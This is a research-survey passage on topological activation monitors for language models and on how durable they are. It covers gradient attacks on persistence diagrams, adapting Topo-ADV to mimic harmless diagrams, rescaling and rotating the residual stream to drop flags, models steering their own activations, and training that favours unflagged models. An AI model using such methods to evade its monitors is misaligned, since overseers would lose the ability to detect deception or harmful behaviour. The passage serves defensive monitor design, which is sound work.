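However, the comparison is biased towards the topological classifier. BERT had to score zero on these 89 attacks, because the program kept only the attacks that fooled it. Almost any other classifier would do better, and a second copy of BERT with different fine-tuning might also have resisted many of them. The altered reviews also often made little sense. One attack changed "very, very slow" to "pretty, perfectly lent", and the correct verdict on such a review is unclear.

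Perez and Reinauer concluded that the stability of persistence images didn't explain the result. They measured how far the images moved in the first ten attacks and found that the images generally changed. For a single head, the size of the change could differ a hundredfold between attacks. The classifier's answer still stayed the same, so they inferred that the robustness must come from the classification itself. This matters for interpreting other experiments, because a topological classifier can resist an attack for reasons unrelated to any stability theorem.

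The number of heads made little difference. With images from between one and 70 heads instead of all 144, the classifier's answer stayed the same on 39 to 52 of the 89 attacks. A classifier with only three heads had the best result. These differences are too small and irregular to show that fewer heads are safer, but they suggest that the full version's protection did not come from its large number of images.

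### Why an attacker can use gradients

The most efficient attacks on neural networks use gradients, which show how a small change in each input number would affect the output. Gradients are easy to compute for a Vietoris-Rips persistence diagram, even though the diagram is produced by an algorithm that sorts and pairs simplices, because every birth and death value is the length of a particular edge.

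In a slightly irregular square, for example, the loop is born when the longest side appears and dies when the shorter diagonal appears. The length of its bar is therefore the length of that diagonal minus the length of that side. For an edge between points x and y, the length is ‖x − y‖, and its gradient with respect to x is

(x − y) / ‖x − y‖,

a vector of length 1 that points away from y. An attacker who wants to shorten the bar moves the ends of the diagonal towards each other. If each end moves by 0.01, the loop's death falls by 0.02, which is the full change that the bottleneck theorem allows.

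*A Topology Layer for Machine Learning* (Brüel-Gabrielsson, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) presents software that performs this calculation for whole diagrams. It records which simplex created each feature and which one destroyed it, then traces their values back to the points or pixels responsible. If several simplices have the same value, the software picks an order for them, which is enough for an attack to proceed. Skraba and Turner's proof of stability relies on the same pairing of simplices, so a diagram can have a stability guarantee and still give an attacker useful gradients. The guarantee limits the attacker's gain per step but not the number of steps.

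An attacker targeting a complete activation monitor would combine these gradients with those of the classifier and the language model. The combined gradient shows how changing each token's embedding would affect the monitor's score. Because tokens are discrete, the attacker would use this gradient to choose promising substitutions and then test them.

Gradients through a persistence diagram are sparse. A loop's birth and death each depend on the length of one edge, so at most four points affect its bar directly. As those points move, different edges can come to determine the birth and death, and the attacker has to recompute the diagram. The mean death of the components is an easier target because it depends on every edge of the minimum spanning tree, and therefore on every point. Shrinking the whole cloud by 1% lowers the mean death by exactly 1%.

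### Attacks aimed at topological features

Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues used their software to attack an image classifier that uses topological features. The classifier computes persistence diagrams by sweeping across an image of a handwritten digit in eight directions, then derives 400 numbers from them. It classified 80% to 85% of digits correctly, which is poor for this easy task.

The researchers then tried to alter 1,000 images so that a classifier would assign each one to a randomly chosen wrong digit. The attack succeeded on every image against two ordinary neural networks and on 25.2% of images against the topological classifier. In one case, two single-pixel holes were enough to change the predicted digit from 4 to 8.

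The stability theorem for images does not protect against these holes. It limits the change in the diagram by the largest change in any one pixel, regardless of how many pixels change. Turning a single pixel from bright to dark makes this limit too loose to be useful, even though a person would barely notice the change. A classifier that relies on the number or length of loops can then mistake a damaged stroke for the two rings of an 8.

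The gap between 25.2% and 100% is evidence that the topological classifier was harder to attack with this method, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier was robust. The attack followed gradients, which are sparse for persistence diagrams, and another search method might have found more successful changes. The attack also had to produce one particular wrong digit, which is harder than producing any wrong digit. An attacker facing a monitor with only two outcomes has just one boundary to cross. Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues write that using topology to make networks more robust would require more work.

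The attack that made PersLay's accuracy collapse was less constrained, since it edited bars directly instead of searching for pixels that produce them. The two experiments used different data and classifiers, so they don't show how much protection comes from forcing an attacker to find such pixels.

*Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) is an attack on 3D shapes that changes both the persistence diagram and the classifier's decision. It starts with a cloud of points on an object's surface and moves each point by no more than a fixed distance. Each step follows the gradient of a sum of three terms, which reward misclassification, reward changes to the diagram, and penalise visible damage to the surface. The attack first shortens the longest bars in the diagram and later tries to lengthen bars and create new ones.

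One attack on the point-cloud classifiers PointNet and DGCNN reached success rates of up to 100% on standard collections of 3D objects. In one example, a classifier labelled a slightly altered aeroplane a piano. But both classifiers take the points themselves as input and compute no persistence diagrams, so the result doesn't measure how well a topological detector resists attack.

It does show that an attacker can change a cloud's diagram while keeping the cloud almost unchanged to the eye. To evade a topological monitor, an attacker would instead want to make the diagram of a harmful cloud resemble that of a harmless one. The method of Nampoothiry and colleagues could be adapted to do this by rewarding similarity to a chosen diagram instead of difference from the original.

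Someone attacking a language model would have less freedom than Topo-ADV, because they can only choose tokens and must preserve the harmful request. These constraints may make evasion much harder than it is for 3D shapes, but they would protect a linear probe in the same way. An experiment would therefore have to attack both a topological monitor and a linear probe to show whether topology itself adds any resistance.

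## Does the guarantee survive if the model itself changes?

Companies update their models regularly, and each update changes the activations that a monitor reads. None of the certificates discussed so far covers these changes, because they all assume fixed weights.

Write h(x, θ) for the activation that a model with weights θ computes for an input x. In the earlier worked example, a topological monitor keeps its flag as long as every activation in the cloud moves by less than 0.2. That guarantee concerns only the monitor, so it remains true whatever happens to the model. But an update replaces θ with new weights θ′, and h(x, θ′) may then be any distance from h(x, θ), even if x is exactly the same text. Carrying the certificate over therefore requires an extra premise:

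distance between h(x, θ′) and h(x, θ) ≤ δ, for every input x in the cloud.

If δ is 0.05, the flag remains after the update, and an attacker must move at least one of the updated model's activations by 0.15 or more to remove it. If δ is 0.2 or more, the certificate no longer guarantees anything.

### How far can an update move activations?

One way to obtain δ is to multiply the size of the weight change by a Lipschitz constant. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, show that such a constant exists for a transformer if its weights stay within fixed limits and its normalisation steps add a small positive number to their divisor. Without that number, the constant for each layer has no uniform limit. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) gives the same kind of bound for individual parts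 of a layer. For simpler networks, *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) builds a bound layer by layer from the sizes of the weight matrices.

These bounds are probably far too loose for a certificate, because a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones before it reaches the monitor. Newhouse and colleagues explain that the effect of changing the weights in one part of a network depends on how much the next part can stretch distances. Suppose an update moves the output of Mistral 7B's first layer by 0.001, and each of the 31 later layers can at most double a distance. The bound at the last layer is then 0.001 × 2^31, or about two million. Bounds for weight changes are therefore loose for the same reason as the input-side bounds, which reached 10^264 for an accurate model.

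A company might at least prove that an update was small. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes proofs that a change in the weights stays within a limit on its norm, its rank or the number of weights it alters. Only the limit on the norm would help here, because a change that has rank one or alters a single weight can still be of any size.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured how far activations move by giving the same prompts to base models and to models trained from them. In a preliminary run on models trained further by reinforcement learning, the cosine of the angle between a prompt's old and new activations was at least 0.9998. If the activation's length stays the same, that is a movement of at most 2% of its length. After distillation, which here means fine-tuning on text from a stronger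 model, the cosine was between 0.79 and 0.96, a movement of 28% to 65% on the same assumption.

The stability theorem guarantees that every bar longer than 8% of an activation's length survives when activations move by 2% of their length. If they move by 28% to 65%, a bar would need to be 1.1 to 2.6 times as long as the activations. No finite bar can be more than twice as long, so the theorem can't guarantee that any finite bar survives the largest of these movements. These figures come from ordinary updates, so they don't limit how far activations could move if the model lost reward for being flagged by a monitor.

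### Two changes that leave the output the same

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) describes several ways that a transformer's weights can undergo large changes without changing its output. Two of them, a rotation and a rescaling, act on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Many monitors take their activations from this stream.

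To rotate the residual stream, we apply the same rotation to the token embeddings and to everything the layers add. Each layer begins by normalising the vector it reads, which means dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation doesn't change that divisor, so the layer receives a rotated copy of the vector it used to receive. We then adjust the weight matrices that read this vector so that they undo the rotation. Every layer now computes the same result as before, and the model writes the same text. (If the normalisation also multiplies each entry by a learned number, we first fold those numbers into the next matrix.)

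The earlier 90-degree rotation moved the activation by about 7.1, well beyond the linear probe's certified radius of 4, and the probe stopped flagging it. But the rotation did not change the persistence diagram, so a topological monitor would make the same decision.

Engineers sometimes rotate a model deliberately, as in *QuaRot* (2024), which uses rotations to make a model easier to run with four-bit numbers. Because they know the rotation, they can apply it to the probe's weight vector too, which restores every score. With ordinary training, nobody knows in advance whether the model will rotate, or by which rotation.

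The example also shows that a topological monitor needs a weaker assumption than a probe does. By the argument behind the stability theorem, if an update changes no pairwise distance between activations by more than η, no birth or death shifts by more than η, however far the activations themselves move. A monitor with a certified bottleneck radius of 0.4 therefore keeps its flag through any update that changes every pairwise distance by less than 0.4. A linear probe has no comparable guarantee, because a rotation can remove its flag without changing any of these distances.

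Rescaling is less favourable to topology. Suppose we multiply everything in the residual stream by a positive number g. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that RMS normalisation gives the same output when its input is rescaled, so each layer receives the same vector as before and the text doesn't change, provided the small number in the divisor is rescaled as well. But every distance between activations, and therefore every bar, is now g times as long. The monitor in the earlier example flags clouds with a mean component death above 7, and the cloud's mean was 7.3. With g = 0.9, the mean falls to 6.57 and the monitor no longer flags the cloud. A small enough g also removes the probe's flag in the example above, because it shrinks w·h but leaves b at −5.

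The rescaling has to cover the whole residual stream. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that scaling only the weight matrices changes what a transformer computes. If the model uses one matrix for both its embeddings and its output, scaling the embeddings also scales the output scores, which requires a further correction.

A designer can make the monitor immune to rescaling by dividing every birth and death by the average length of the activations in the cloud, so that g cancels. This makes the certificate somewhat smaller. If no activation moves by more than 1% of the average length, that average also changes by at most 1%. For a loop that dies at 1.5 times the average length, the death could then shift by about 3.5% of the average length with the division, compared with 2% without it.

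The choice of divisor also matters. Dividing by the mean component death would make that mean equal to 1 in every cloud, erasing the differences in the statistic that best identified poisoned prompts for Fay and colleagues. Some of their other statistics, such as persistent entropy, already don't depend on scale, but entropy has no Lipschitz constant.

Normalising the diagram does not help a monitor that reads the value vectors inside an attention layer. Attention averages these vectors and then multiplies the result by an output matrix. Li and Shen note that any invertible matrix can transform the values without changing the model's output, if its inverse is built into the output matrix. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes the same symmetry. For example, tripling one coordinate turns a unit square of values into a rectangle with sides of 1 and 3. The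 square's loop lasts from 1 to 1.414, while the rectangle's lasts from 3 to 3.162. Because the shape has changed, no single divisor can restore the original diagram, even though the model's output is identical. A topological monitor is therefore better placed on the residual stream.

### Do real updates behave like rotations?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained transformers with the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, and that the same is true of successive checkpoints of one training run. If this held for large models, a topological monitor could keep working after many updates that break an ordinary probe. But the evidence comes from small models, the largest with about 70 million parameters. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that, between different model families, flexible maps fit the activations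 better than rotations do. This is only weak evidence against the rotation hypothesis, because the families differ in architecture and a more flexible map usually fits better.

Bakker and Louizos (2026) provide a more direct test in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of prompts, called anchors. Their probes therefore use relations between activations, as a topological monitor does, but don't compute persistence. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on examples of refusals and measured how well the old probes still ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones. The table shows the loss on this ranking measure in percentage points, as a range over four versions of the fine-tuning.

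| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 8.0–9.8 | 4.8–8.1 |
| Angles, all sampled layers combined, old anchor activations | 3.3–4.2 | 0.1–1.2 |
| Angles, single layers, old anchor activations | 4.0–7.4 | 6.5–13.0 |
| Angles, single layers, anchors rerun on the updated model | 2.6–7.6 | 3.3–6.7 |

The fine-tuning did more than rotate and rescale the activations. If it had done only that, rerunning the anchors would have kept every angle the same, and the losses in the last row would be zero. But the single-layer probes with rerun anchors lost less than the ordinary probes in all eight comparisons, which suggests that relations between activations are somewhat more durable than the activations themselves. Combining layers helped more than rerunning the anchors did, and that benefit is unrelated to topology.

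Ordinary probes can also tolerate moderate rotations. In the successor models that Tsatsos studied, the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probe's ranking measure never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points. A 35-degree turn leaves 82% of the separation between the classes along the probe's old direction, and the actual loss of separation was smaller than expected from the rotation alone.

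Other updates, especially fine-tuning, do more damage. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen linear probes on 2,520 combinations of model, task, layer, update and training sample. Storing the weights at lower precision lowered the ranking measure by five points or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for private information had such drops most often (57% of cases) and probes for refusals least often (8%). Retraining the probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the activations but no longer lay along the old direction.

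A probe's threshold can also fail after a model change even if its ranking of prompts stays stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ranking measure changed by at most 0.6 percentage points in any comparison. Certificates depend on the distance from a score to its threshold, so shifting all scores by the same amount changes every certified radius even if the ranking stays perfect.

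### What happens when training favours an unflagged model?

Shire and Kim describe studies from 2025 that trained models so that their activations no longer triggered some monitors, though success varied by type of monitor. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that most of the 25 models they tested can partly steer their own activations when instructed to.

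No one appears to have published a test of either kind on a monitor that uses persistence diagrams. Fay and colleagues did not train the models in their sandbagging experiments to evade a topological monitor.

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on this question. Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned four models on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or both, and computed the same 41 statistics as Fay and colleagues at intervals during training. The persistence diagrams changed most early in training. In three of the models, the diagrams changed even though the models refused only about 2% to 3% of harmful prompts throughout. The entropy of the component bars fell in those three models and rose in the fourth, which had already been trained to follow instructions. An entropy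 threshold set before fine-tuning could therefore end up too high or too low, even if nobody tried to evade the monitor. Malhotra and colleagues did not train a detector, so the size of the effect on a monitor's error rate is unknown.

Under deliberate pressure, a topological diagram might be harder to change than a linear probe's reading without damaging the model. A linear probe reads one direction out of 4,096, so a model might move the information the probe detects to other directions while leaving nearly everything else unchanged. A diagram's statistics depend on distances among many activations. The model uses those distances to treat similar inputs similarly, so distorting them could make it less capable. Bakker and Louizos's results are consistent with this, but their fine-tuning did not reward changing the angles.

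However, a model has fewer conditions to meet to evade a topological monitor that gives a whole batch one score than to evade a linear probe that scores each prompt. For a batch of 4,096 harmful prompts, the probe requires all 4,096 scores to stay below the threshold, while the topological monitor sets only one condition. The diagram also fixes fewer than one in a thousand of the distances between the activations, and it doesn't change if they all shift together. Unless the designer normalises the diagram, a model could also shorten every bar by rescaling its activations, without becoming less capable.

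Mathematically, these invariances leave the model room to change, but it is only a conjecture that such changes would reduce its ability. Training may rarely produce them, or may produce them only by making the model worse. Until someone tests this, a designer has no reason to assume that a topological monitor is harder to evade through training than a linear probe.

### What would recertifying restore?

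A company can compute a new certificate after each update instead of proving that the old one still holds. It runs the updated model on stored labelled examples, refits the monitor, and recalculates the margins and certified radii. Computing the diagrams would take under seven hours on one graphics processor with 64 clouds per class at each of five layers, as in the main experiment of Fay and colleagues. That is practical for each release but not for every training step.

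The new certificate is as good as any other for a fixed model. Some of the monitor's ordinary performance can also be restored without new labels. Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, which returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in their first set of comparisons. In one set of tests, Duan repaired all 111 stale probes that needed repair by fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. Such a map does not necessarily repair the threshold. When Shire and Kim tried one common type, the false-positive rate still missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case.

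Companies can also check whether an update has changed the threshold's false-positive rate. Shire and Kim estimated the new rate from the mean and spread of the scores on stored harmless prompts. In their first set of updates, this check caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on ranking caught only 2%. The check also correctly cleared 90% of the remaining cases.

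None of these checks shows whether the monitor still catches the behaviour it was built for. Testing that requires harmful examples, which are hard to keep up to date for deception. The stored lies came from the old model, so running the updated model over those transcripts records its activations while it reads another model's lies. These may differ from its activations when it lies itself. If the update has made the model's activations during lying resemble its honest ones, the monitor can pass every stored test and still miss new lies. Recertifying would then correctly guarantee that the monitor's decision stays the same within a given radius, even though that decision is wrong.

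Refitting has to continue for as long as training does. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared probes that stayed frozen during training with probes that the researchers kept updating or refitted from scratch. The updated and refitted probes changed direction by up to about 90 degrees, so a certificate for the original probe would have been of little use by the end. If a refitted monitor's flags also affect the reward, further training again favours activations that the monitor misses, and its new certificate stops applying when the weights next change.
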